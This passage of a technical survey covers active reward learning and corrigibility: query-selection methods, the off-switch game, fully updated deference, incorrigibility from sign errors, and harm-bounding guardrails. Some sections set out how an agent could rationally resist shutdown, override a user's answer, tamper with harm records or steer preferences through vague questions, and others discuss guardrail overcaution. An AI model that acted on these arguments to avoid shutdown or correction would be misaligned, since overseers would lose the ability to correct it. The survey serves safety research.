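where *N* is the number of demonstrations and *B* is the largest possible size of the reward weights. *D* grows with the number of independent parts of the reward that the listed environments can reveal. The number *g* measures how strongly the best behaviour in the new environment depends on parts that none of them reveals. If the list has no maze with lava and the best route in the new environment depends on how bad lava is, then *g* is above zero. A million demonstrations would shrink the first term almost to nothing, but they would leave the second one unchanged.

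## Choosing questions that separate actions instead of hypotheses

Active inverse reward design and several of its successors choose questions by how much the answers reveal about the reward function. A system that only has to pick an action can often stop asking much earlier, because the same action is best under many reward functions. It could compute the value of every sequence of questions, but that takes too long, and looking only one question ahead misses questions that are useful only together. Researchers have therefore looked for simpler ways to score questions by how much they help the system choose an action.

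### Cutting the links between groups of hypotheses

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) proposed *equivalence class edge cutting* in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*. The system groups its hypotheses by which action is best under each. It then links every pair of hypotheses from different groups and weights each link by the product of their probabilities. An answer rules out some hypotheses and cuts every link attached to them. The system asks the question that would cut the most weight on average, and stops when no links remain. The same action is then best under all the remaining hypotheses, though there may still be many of them.

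Suppose a system has eight equally plausible hypotheses. Action A is best under the first seven and action B under the eighth, so there are seven links between hypotheses with different best actions, all attached to the eighth. The system can ask whether the true hypothesis is among the first four or the last four, or it can ask whether the eighth is true.

| | Separate the first four from the last four | Ask whether the eighth is true |
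|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 bit | 0.54 bits |
| Links cut on average | 5.5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Chance of settling the action | 50% | 100% |

If the truth is among the first four hypotheses, the four-four question rules out the eighth and cuts all seven links. Otherwise it cuts four, so it cuts 5.5 on average. Asking about the eighth hypothesis cuts all seven whatever the answer. A system that maximizes information gain would still choose the four-four question. If it kept halving the set, it would need an average of 1.75 questions to settle the action and three to find the true hypothesis, while edge cutting settles the action with one question.

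Golovin and colleagues describe a more extreme case, where the system can ask about only one hypothesis at a time. If there are 1,000 equally plausible hypotheses and just one favours B, all the questions have the same information gain. A system that chooses by information gain may need about 500 questions on average, while edge cutting starts by asking about the hypothesis that favours B.

A system can measure information gain about the best action instead of the hypothesis. This works for the eight hypotheses, where the four-four question gives only 0.14 bits about the action and the other gives 0.54. But it fails for the traveller who may need a plug adapter. Learning only the laptop's plug type gives no information about whether to pack the adapter, so both this measure and one-step value of information are zero. Edge cutting does better. Two of the four combinations of plug and socket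 call for an adapter and two don't, which makes four links. Learning the plug type rules out two combinations and cuts three of the links, so the system asks about the plug and then the socket.

Golovin and colleagues proved that this difference can be very large. In one of their constructions with 1,024 possible actions, edge cutting finds the best action in eleven questions. A system that scores each question only by how the answer would change the probabilities of the actions needs about 512 on average.

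### What the guarantee assumes

Golovin and colleagues also proved that edge cutting never needs many times more questions than the best possible strategy. If *p* is the plausibility of the least plausible hypothesis at the start, the expected number of questions is at most

2 ln(1/*p*) + 1

times the minimum. This factor is 5.2 for eight equally plausible hypotheses and 28.6 for a million. The proof assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list, that the initial plausibilities are correct, and that each hypothesis fully determines the answer to every question.

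People sometimes answer wrongly, which breaks the last assumption. Golovin and colleagues restore it by treating each combination of a hypothesis and a pattern of mistakes as a separate hypothesis. Each original hypothesis becomes 20 if exactly one of 20 answers is wrong, but about a million if any number of them could be wrong, and the method then needs an approximation. Mistakes can also make it impossible to be certain of the best action. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that some of the original links may then remain after every available question has been asked. The system can still aim to choose the action it would have chosen after hearing all the answers.

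Golovin and colleagues tested a fast approximation on simulated people who chose between lotteries, to find which of four economic theories explained their choices. The approximation identified the right theory more often than information gain when the theories' parameters were known, and slightly less often when they were uncertain. One-step value of information did worse than random questions. *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) extended edge cutting to neural networks that request labels in batches.

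Edge cutting does not account for the stakes, so a link has the same weight whether the wrong action would waste a minute or destroy a flower bed. The system also keeps asking until it has cut every link, so a hypothesis with a plausibility of one in a billion can prolong the questioning. A practical system could use edge cutting to choose its questions, but stop once perfect information would be worth less than the burden of another question.

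### Hypotheses with several acceptable actions

Often more than one action is good enough. Suppose a system is choosing a film for someone who likes either horror and comedy, comedy and westerns, or westerns and horror. Any two of these hypotheses share an acceptable genre. If the system linked only pairs that share none, it would have no links and would stop at once, even though no genre is acceptable under all three hypotheses.

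Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, solved this by linking larger sets of hypotheses. In the film example, one link joins all three hypotheses, and ruling out any one of them cuts the link. The system stops when at least one action is acceptable under every remaining hypothesis. If each link joins *k* hypotheses, the factor in the guarantee becomes *k* ln(1/*p*) + 1, which equals the earlier factor when *k* is 2.

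They tested the method on 1,682 films. A simulated user had one film in mind and repeatedly said which of two others was more like it, and the system could stop once it found a suitable category. With eight categories and two acceptable ones per film, the new method needed 6.7 questions on average. Ordinary edge cutting, with each film assigned to one of its acceptable categories, needed 8, and one-step value of information needed 10.3. With twelve categories and four acceptable ones per film, the new method needed 5.3.

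The method did only about as well as one-step value of information in a task where a robot felt for a microwave oven before pushing its button. Two or three touches were usually enough. The method also assumes error-free answers, and its computation time grows exponentially with *k*. On the film data, the computation took 0.026 seconds for *k* = 2 but up to two minutes for *k* = 5.

### Comparing policies that might be best

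An agent that acts over many steps can have too many policies to group its hypotheses in this way. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore consider only policies that might be best. In their example, a robot can make four moves to collect food for a person, and it doesn't know how much the person likes cherries, pears, apples or corn. The only two routes that could be best both collect the cherry and skip the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four.

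The general rule uses the difference between the policies' total rewards. If *f*₁(*s*) and *f*₂(*s*) are how often two policies are expected to visit state *s*, and *r*(*s*) is its reward, this difference is

Σₛ (*f*₁(*s*) − *f*₂(*s*)) *r*(*s*).

The system draws several reward functions according to their plausibility and finds a good policy for each. It picks the two policies whose difference in expected return is most uncertain, then asks the question with the highest information gain about that difference. States that both policies visit equally often don't affect this difference. Suppose one route collects the apple and the other the corn, and the four ratings are independent with a variance of 1. The difference then has a variance of 2. Asking about the apple lowers it to 1, while asking about the cherry doesn't change it.

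Lindner and colleagues tested this with a program answering all the questions. In one experiment, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, the method's regret was 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random questions and 13.3 for questions chosen by information gain about the reward. The method asked mainly about the parts of the corridor that mattered to the robot's policy, so the reward function it learned was not necessarily more accurate overall. It took about 40 hours of computing, while the alternatives took two or three. On eight standard locomotion tasks, the method learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few.

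Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that asking wherever the person's next action is hardest to predict can fail completely. Their grid included a "jail" square that no one can leave, where every action has the same result. A demonstrator there acts at random, so the next action is as unpredictable as possible. A system using this rule asked for demonstrations only from the jail and learned nothing about the mud, water and lava elsewhere.

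### Learning rewards up to the behaviour they produce

A reward function may be needed for many choices, perhaps in a different place from where people answered the questions. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer choose a measure *f*(*h*, *h*′) of how similarly two reward functions behave. For example, it could measure how well each one predicts the choices that the other would lead to. The system then picks the question that maximizes

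Σ_y P(*y*) E[*f*(*h*, *h*′) | *y*],

where *h* and *h*′ are two reward functions drawn independently according to their plausibility after answer *y*. It gains nothing by distinguishing reward functions that behave alike. Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is a special case, in which *f* is the logarithm of a hypothesis's plausibility.

The method did better than information gain on all three tasks tested, by up to 85% on one of the measures. In each task, the system learned a reward function in one setting and used it in another. In one, it learned where a patient wanted a spoon by asking about a simulated robot arm, then used this with a different arm. In another, it learned about writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and applied this to a philosophy forum. A program gave the answers, which matched the true reward function about 95% of the time.

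The method still looks only one question ahead, and its guarantee requires a measure with diminishing returns. Suppose *f* is 1 when two hypotheses agree about packing the adapter and 0 when they don't. The average of *f* starts at one half and stays there after a question about the plug or the socket alone, so the method assigns no value to either question.

Ellis and colleagues also discuss a 2020 rule by Wilde, Kulić and Smith. Under this rule, the system looks for two plausible reward functions where acting on one would cause high regret if the other were true, then asks the person to compare the best behaviour under each. This finds the best behaviour faster than choosing questions by information gain, but the system must be able to compute the best behaviour for any reward function.

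Information gain still does well against cruder methods. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared it with choosing questions by disagreement and by entropy, using five ways of learning rewards. Of the three, only information gain did at least as well as random questions with all five.

### Questions that need no probabilities

All of these methods except the simplest forms of disagreement need plausibilities, and a system may have no good basis for them. *Minimax regret* requires only a range of possible rewards. The system chooses the policy whose regret would be smallest in the worst case:

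min over π of max over *r* and π′ of [*G*ᵣ(π′) − *G*ᵣ(π)],

where *G*ᵣ(π) is the total reward of policy π if the reward function is *r*, and π′ is any other policy.

Suppose the delivery robot knows that taking the road is worth 3, and that crossing the garden is worth somewhere between −50 and 10. If it must choose without asking, crossing could cause a regret of up to 53 and the road a regret of up to 7, so it takes the road. It can also ask whether crossing is worth at least −20, the middle of the range. A "no" proves that the road is best. After a "yes", it can ask about −5, then 2.5. If all the answers are "yes", crossing is worth between 2.5 and 10, so the robot can cross with a regret of at most 0.5, even though it still doesn't know exactly what crossing is worth.

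*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) used yes-or-no questions of this kind. The system finds the policy that could outperform its current one by the most, given the remaining uncertainty about rewards. It then asks about uncertain rewards that either policy would collect often.

On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the system reduced its worst-case regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, while the ranges for the rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width. A rule that always halved the widest range reduced the total width to 15.6% of the original but lowered regret more slowly. In a simulated task of allocating computing resources, the system asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action.

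*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies minimax regret to side effects. In its example, a robot has to switch something off as quickly as possible. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and slower ones involve opening a door or moving boxes. The robot treats any unapproved change as forbidden. Before asking, it finds the best route for each combination of approvals that could affect its choice. One box and one door are not involved in any of these routes, so it never asks about them.

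If the robot may ask a single question about up to *k* possible changes, it picks the set with the smallest worst-case regret compared with asking about any other set. In simulations with ten carpets, a simpler greedy method did nearly as well when *k* was small, but fell behind when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. This robot still won't make unapproved changes after a badly chosen question, so the question only makes it slower. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* covers robots that start with no policy they know to be safe. Such a robot aims to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, by asking about as few side effects as possible.

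Minimax regret has a drawback similar to the most cautious rule's. It ignores plausibility, so a far-fetched possibility affects the result as much as a likely one. If the robot's range for crossing the garden extended to −50 billion, the robot would need about 30 more yes-or-no questions to narrow the range to its earlier width, even if nobody thought such a loss was at all likely.

### Asking only for advice worth its price

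*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) tests a more direct approach with an agent that can ask a language model what to do. Before each call, the agent predicts the possible answers, works out what it would do after each, and estimates the gain over acting without advice. It subtracts a safety margin from this estimate and asks only if the result is at least the price of a call. After getting the advice, it checks separately whether to follow it.

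The experiment ran 60 episodes with the smaller of two language models on a task where the agent had to reach an object in a simple grid world.

| When the agent asked | Average return | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 |
| At every step | 0.056 | 3,408 |
| When it was uncertain | 0.087 | 557 |
| When the estimated gain exceeded the price | 0.122 | 75 |

Always asking did harm because the advice was often bad. Asking when uncertain didn't help either. Results with the larger language model were similar. In a second task, however, no method of asking did better than never asking, and the agent still made about 60 calls.

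To check whether the agent was asking at the right moments or only asking less often, Shihab and colleagues then compared it with agents that made the same number of calls at random moments or early in training. Across two tasks and two language models, it clearly beat random timing in only one of four comparisons, and it never clearly beat early calls. The benefit therefore came mostly from making few calls. In a small artificial problem where the researchers could calculate the exact value of each call, the agent timed its calls well. It made 0.12 calls per episode and got 47% of the improvement that perfect advice would have brought. The difficulty in the more realistic tasks was estimating that value. These experiments tested a language model's advice about how to complete a task, rather than a person's answers about what they want.

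### When the actions change

Whether the same action is best under two hypotheses depends on which actions and tasks the system considers. Suppose the system with eight hypotheses later has to choose between action C, which is best under the first four, and action D, which is best under the last four. If it began by asking about the eighth hypothesis, it will usually have to ask another question, for an average total of 1.9 questions for the two tasks. If it had first asked whether the true hypothesis was among the first four, the average would have been 1.5.

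Edge cutting would have selected the four-four question if the system had been given both tasks. It would have grouped the hypotheses by the best action in each task, which makes 19 links between hypotheses in different groups. The four-four question cuts 17.5 of these links on average, while the question about the eighth hypothesis cuts 8.5. Information gain selected the four-four question, the better choice, without using the second task.

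Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They designed their method to find a good policy in one environment, and the reward function it learns may not work well in others. If someone removes a wall so that the robot can reach the pear, the robot will have no rating for pears. This is a small problem if the robot still represents its uncertainty and can ask again. But if it has kept only its average estimate of each reward, it will treat its initial guess about pears as though someone had confirmed it.

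Ellis and colleagues' method has the same limit, because the designer has to choose which situations the similarity measure covers. Ellis and colleagues recommend situations that are representative of those where people will use the reward function. If the designer considers only tasks that involve living people, a reward function that rewards cheerful dolls can count as equivalent to one that doesn't. The system then has no reason to ask about dolls until it can build them, and even then it will ask only if it recalculates which hypotheses lead to the same action.

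## When an agent misjudges the value of asking

An agent calculates the value of a question from its own beliefs. If it believes a harmful action is safe, it will usually see no point in asking about the harm.

In the garden example, crossing is 55 worse than taking the road if people care about the flower bed. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2 that they care, but the robot assigns only 0.001. It then values the answer at 0.001 × 55 = 0.055. If asking reduces the total value by 1, the robot crosses without asking. At the correct probability of 0.2, crossing is worth −3.8 on average and asking first is worth 7.2 − 1 = 6.2, so the robot loses an average of 10 by not asking.

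An answer would be worth 0.2 × 55 = 11 to this robot, 200 times the value it calculates. A robot with correct beliefs would gain only 4.4 from the answer, because it would have taken the road without asking.

The opposite mistake, overestimating the hypothesis's plausibility, does less damage. If the hypothesis deserves 0.001 and the robot gives it 0.2, the robot asks an unnecessary question and loses about 0.95. The robot's estimate can also be quite inaccurate without doing harm. With a penalty of 1 per question, the robot starts asking at a plausibility of 1/55, or about 1.8%. If the hypothesis deserves 0.2, an estimate eleven times too low would still be just high enough for the robot to ask.

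Some doubt about its own model would also help the robot. Suppose it allows a 10% chance that its model is badly wrong and that the hypothesis should have a plausibility of 0.2. The averaged plausibility is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209, the answer is worth 1.15, and the robot asks. But the 10% is also a belief, and it could be too low.

### The off-switch game

A long-running dispute in AI safety concerns how far uncertainty about people's preferences gives an agent a reason to defer to them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot considering an action whose value to a person, *U*, it doesn't know. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off. If the person allows the action exactly when *U* is at least 0, then proposing it beats the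 robot's best alternative by

Δ = min(E[max(*U*, 0)], E[max(−*U*, 0)]).

This is the value of learning for certain whether the action is good or bad. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether *U* is positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, while proposing it first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking at once is worth 40 and proposing is worth 40.5.

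The gain from deferring can shrink quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If *U* follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, deferring gains 0.083. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it gains 0.0042, and with 0.25 only about 0.000002. Even a tiny burden from interrupting someone would then outweigh the gain.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, but they also found that exaggerated uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many options.

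### When the person may be wrong

The robot also has less reason to defer if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A robot that is certain of what people want will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

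In the second hotel example, Neth calculates that deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε if Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with probability ε. Booking at once is worth 40, so an error probability above about 1.2% is enough to make deferring worse.

At an error rate of 2%, a "no" lowers the probability that Alice wants the hotel from 90% to about 16%. Booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, because she gains 45 on average if she wants it and loses only 5 if she doesn't. The assistant would let her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth therefore distinguishes learning from deferring, which also requires the agent to obey.

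This is reasonable from the assistant's point of view, and the assistant may be right if its prior is sound. But Neth notes that the off-switch game was meant to work without designers having to get the details of the prior right, and those details matter again once answers can mislead.

An agent can also misjudge how reliable people are. In the garden example with a plausibility of 0.2, an answer from a person who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 2.86. If the robot believes the error rate is 30%, it calculates that asking is worth nothing and takes the road. With 1 subtracted for each question, the robot loses 1.86 by not asking.

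Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an AI system assisting such a person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. It also finds that, surprisingly, letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the system defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this general kind will accept shutdown if four conditions hold, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed.

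### Errors in the agent's model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a single programming error can remove an agent's incentive to defer. In one of the paper's games, an action is worth either 2 or −50, depending on a preference the agent doesn't know, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the agent scores the action at 2 or 54.

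Both of those scores are higher than the 1 for the alternative and the 0 for shutting down. The faulty agent is uncertain about the person's preference, but no answer could change its action, so it calculates that every question is worth nothing. In 5% of games, the error coincides with the harmful preference and the person loses 50. These losses lower the average by 2.5, and since the person can never get more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

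If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown commands, the person can get an average of 0.9. But a faulty agent may then avoid situations where the shutdown button works. Giving it a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because then it shuts down even when its reward function is correct. Carey argued for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and an agent that has no incentive to remove or bypass it.

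*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines less drastic errors. Its robot receives orders, infers the person's preferences from them, and may disobey. With a correct model, it does better than a robot that always obeys an imperfect person. In simulations, however, a robot whose model left out some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient, and still did better than one that always obeyed. This is a reason to give a system too many hypotheses instead of too few, though more hypotheses can lead to more questions.

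Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders, perhaps ten. For each one, it infers the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose the action it was ordered to take. If they often would not, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying.

The test can't catch every error. Carey describes an agent whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. When the person orders the good action, the model predicts the order perfectly, but after the trial period the agent performs the bad one every time.

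### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about *U* only from the person's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to relying on uncertainty at all.

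Suppose a system has two equally plausible hypotheses about what people value. The best outcome under each is worth 10 if that hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise, so the system can expect 5 if it acts now. If it shuts down, people will pursue their values less efficiently and achieve 7, so shutting down is better than guessing. But the system could stay on, study people until it knows which hypothesis is true, and then achieve 10. If studying them uses up less than 3 of that value, the system prefers it to shutting down. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

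People may want to shut a system down because its method of learning values leads to the wrong ones, though its resistance to shutdown might do no harm if it would end up with the right values. Uncertainty that the system can't resolve doesn't help, because the system averages over the remaining hypotheses and acts as though the average were a fixed goal.

Russell and Yudkowsky debated this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that a system could become certain of a very bad goal only if its prior had ruled out the true one. A system with a broad prior would act cautiously and ask permission while it had more to learn. He added that the off-switch argument also applies to the plan to stay on and keep observing, unless that plan is guaranteed to be harmless. He also argued that if the system's final goal were slightly wrong and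 people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than on their own.

Yudkowsky answered that a system will stop learning, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects further evidence to be worth less than what it would give up to gather it. He expects that by that point, any learning rule people can now write down would have led the system to a goal far from human values.

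Russell's reply works if the system's hypotheses include something close to the truth and give it a reasonable probability. Otherwise, the system can make the garden robot's mistake on a larger scale and can't detect it from its own calculations. The dispute is therefore mainly about realizability. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is more pessimistic, conjecturing that real agents will usually treat their goals as settled, in which case the argument from uncertainty doesn't apply to them.

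### Planning for the worst plausible case

An agent could rely less on exact plausibilities. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an idealized agent that considers many world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. The agent adds world-models to a set, starting with the most plausible, until their combined plausibility exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across the set.

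In the garden example, the robot's choice under this rule depends heavily on β. If the flower-bed hypothesis has a plausibility of 0.001, a robot with β = 95% leaves it out and crosses. With β = 99.95%, the robot includes it, finds a worst case of −50, and takes the road. If 0.001 was correct, the robot loses 5.4 on every delivery by taking the road, until someone tells it that it may cross.

A purely pessimistic agent would have little reason to try anything new. Neth notes that agents which pay special attention to bad outcomes sometimes prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead them. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a separate rule for asking. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of a human mentor, with more plausible models drawn more often. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's worst case,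 by a random margin, or if every policy has a worst case of zero.

This agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of disaster, even one that its designers can't define. Let μ be the true world-model, and imagine a twin that makes the same predictions until the disaster happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until then, the data can't tell the two apart, so the twin keeps the same plausibility relative to μ. If the agent's set includes the twin, causing the disaster has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another action or defers. The probability that it never causes the disaster before it has happened is at least

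1 − (1 − β)/(*c* *w*(μ)),

where *w*(μ) is the initial plausibility of the true world-model and *c* is the twin's plausibility relative to it. If *w*(μ) is 1% and *c* is 0.1, keeping the risk below 1% requires β = 99.999%. The agent must then take very unlikely world-models seriously, almost as the most cautious rule does.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. But they don't prove a limit on the total number of questions, which depends on how quickly that probability falls. If the probability at step *t* were 1/*t*, the agent would ask about 14 times in its first million steps. If it were 1/√*t*, the agent would ask about 2,000 times. The guarantee also requires the true world-model to be on the agent's list, and the mentor could still cause the disaster. The calculation is intractable except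 with very simple sets of world-models, though the same idea later inspired an imitation learner.

### Putting an upper limit on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to a guardrail that can reject an agent's proposed actions. They compare it to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. If even the member who predicts the most harm considers an action safe enough, the action is also safe enough according to the correct theory.

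The guardrail ranks theories by plausibility to keep far-fetched ones off the committee. It keeps a theory only if the theory's plausibility is at least α times the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial plausibility, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the committee's highest estimate of harm is never below the true theory's estimate. If the true theory's initial plausibility is 0.001 and the guarantee should hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.00005.

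In a test of this guardrail, an agent chose among ten levers on a simulated gambling machine for up to 25 turns, and the machine exploded if a payout was too high. The agent considered 1,024 theories of how the payouts worked. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. Explosions were rare with α close to 0, but the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' estimates of harm.

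In this experiment, the episode ended if the guardrail rejected every action. A practical system could ask a person instead, but with a small α it would ask about almost everything. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour, which could rule out some of these theories.

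### Questions that shape their answers

All these methods treat an answer as evidence about preferences that people already have. But Neth points out that a proposal might change what Alice wants. An assistant that tries to satisfy her preferences could then gain by making them easier to satisfy, without interfering with its off switch. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes value learning as a process in which an agent selects the values it will come to have. If the agent already prefers some of the possible values, it has a reason to avoid questions that might lead to the others.

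An agent that treats answers purely as evidence can't steer itself in this way if its model of how people respond is correct. Whichever question it picks, its plausibilities after the answer will on average equal those it had before. This isn't guaranteed if the model is wrong, so the agent could then steer itself through its choice of questions.

Suppose the garden robot gives the flower-bed hypothesis its correct plausibility of 0.2 and asks, "Shall I take the quick way?" People who don't mind about the flower bed say "yes" 95% of the time. Those who do mind say "yes" 90% of the time, because the question doesn't remind them of the flowers. A "yes" therefore lowers the plausibility only to 0.19, and a robot that understands this still takes the road. A robot that treats every "yes" as informed permission expects to gain 4.4 by asking, but it does 5.7 worse than if it had taken the road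 without asking.

Rewarding the robot for approval would make this worse. The vague question gets a "yes" 94% of the time, while a clear question about the flower bed would get permission 80% of the time, so the robot would learn to ask the vague one.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a related problem with records of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records it. Their predictions match until the recording process fails, so earlier data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

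### How accurate the agent's confidence has to be

An agent's confidence can be accurate enough for ordinary predictions but far too rough for deciding when to ask. The learned reward in the 2026 training run described earlier was off by about 0.05. An error of that size could make a plausibility of 5% look like zero, though the garden robot should ask at anything above 1.8%. Formenti and colleagues' five preference models were wrong 8% of the time even on the comparisons where they disagreed least, so close agreement between such models can't justify a plausibility as low as 0.1%.

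Engineers can test an agent's confidence by checking a random sample of the actions that it rates as having a 0.1% chance of harm. If about 165 actions all turn out harmless, the engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below 1.8%. Confirming a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 actions, all harmless.

Even then, the result applies only to actions like those in the sample. An agent that searches for the best-looking action can still favour the rare harmful ones, as with the badly measured options described earlier, and calculate that asking about them has almost no value.

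## Learners that ask when their most plausible models disagree

An agent can ask a person to choose whenever its plausible models disagree about what to do, without calculating what an answer is worth. This resembles the most cautious rule, except that the agent ignores models of very low plausibility. Theorists have proved that such learners are safe and ask less and less often, though the proven upper limits on the number of questions are often enormous.

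*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents a learner of this kind that copies a person, the *demonstrator*. Earlier theory of imitation learning assumed that the environment restarts, so that a self-driving car could start again after a crash. This imitator gets no restarts and no separate training phase, so it has to be careful from its first step. The demonstrator may also act partly at random, so a single surprising choice doesn't refute a model, whereas it would for a KWIK learner that receives exact answers.

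### How the imitator decides

Each model of the demonstrator assigns a probability to every action in every situation. The imitator uses Bayes' rule to update how plausible each model is, based only on the actions the demonstrator chose.

1. It keeps the most plausible models by the same rule as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, which requires each one to have at least α times the combined plausibility of itself and all those ranked above it.
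2. For each action *a*, it finds *q*(*a*), the lowest probability that any kept model gives to that action. It takes the action with this probability.
3. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ = 1 − Σₐ *q*(*a*), it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the delivery robot copies a person who sometimes crosses the garden and sometimes takes the road. It has four models of this person, and α is 0.01.

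| Model | Plausibility | Garden | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 90% | 10% |
| B | 0.3 | 70% | 30% |
| C | 0.099 | 20% | 80% |
| D | 0.001 | 0% | 100% |

The robot keeps model C, which has about 10% of the combined plausibility of the first three models, but drops model D, which has 0.1% of the total. Among the models it keeps, the lowest probabilities are 20% for the garden and 10% for the road, so the robot asks 70% of the time. If later answers make C implausible enough to drop, the lowest probabilities become 70% and 10%, and the robot asks 20% of the time. With α = 0.0005, the robot would have kept D and would never have crossed the garden without asking.

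Taking the lowest probability makes the imitator cautious. Suppose C is the true model. The robot crosses the garden on its own 20% of the time, and the person sends it across in another 0.7 × 20% = 14% of cases, for a total of 34%. In general, as long as the imitator keeps the true model, it is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the demonstrator to take any given action, so it never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

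The robot doesn't ask just because the person acts randomly. If all the kept models agree that the person tosses a coin between two actions, the lowest probability any model gives each action is 50%, so the robot tosses its own coin. It would therefore not get stuck asking about the "jail" square in Bajgar and colleagues' grid.

### Three guarantees

Let *w* be the true model's plausibility at the start. The first theorem is that the imitator keeps the true model at every step with probability at least

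1 − α/*w*.

The guarantee for the guardrail depends on α in the same way. The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true model's plausibility never rises on average as answers come in. This reciprocal starts at 1/*w*, so the probability that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/*w*.

The second theorem limits how often the imitator asks. If θₜ is its probability of asking at step *t* and |*A*| is the number of actions, then

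E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |*A*| α⁻³ (24/*w* + 12).

The cube comes from the proof, which first bounds the total squared disagreement among the kept models on the choices the imitator observes. The imitator observes the demonstrator's choice only when it asks, which adds a third factor of θ.

A finite sum of cubed probabilities means the learner can't keep asking at a constant rate forever, but the total number of questions can still be unlimited. For example, if the probability of asking at step *t* were 1/√*t*, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, yet the questions would never stop. If *S* is the right-hand side of the bound, the expected number of questions in the first *t* steps is at most *S*^(1/3) *t*^(2/3). With *S* = 1,000, that allows up to 100,000 questions in the first million steps.

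The third theorem concerns events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator did everything. Suppose a bad event would then happen within *t* steps with probability *p*. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the imitator keeps the true model throughout, is at most

*t*²*S* / (27 *W*(*x*)³), where *x* = *t*^(2/3) *S*^(1/3) / (3*p*^(1/3)),

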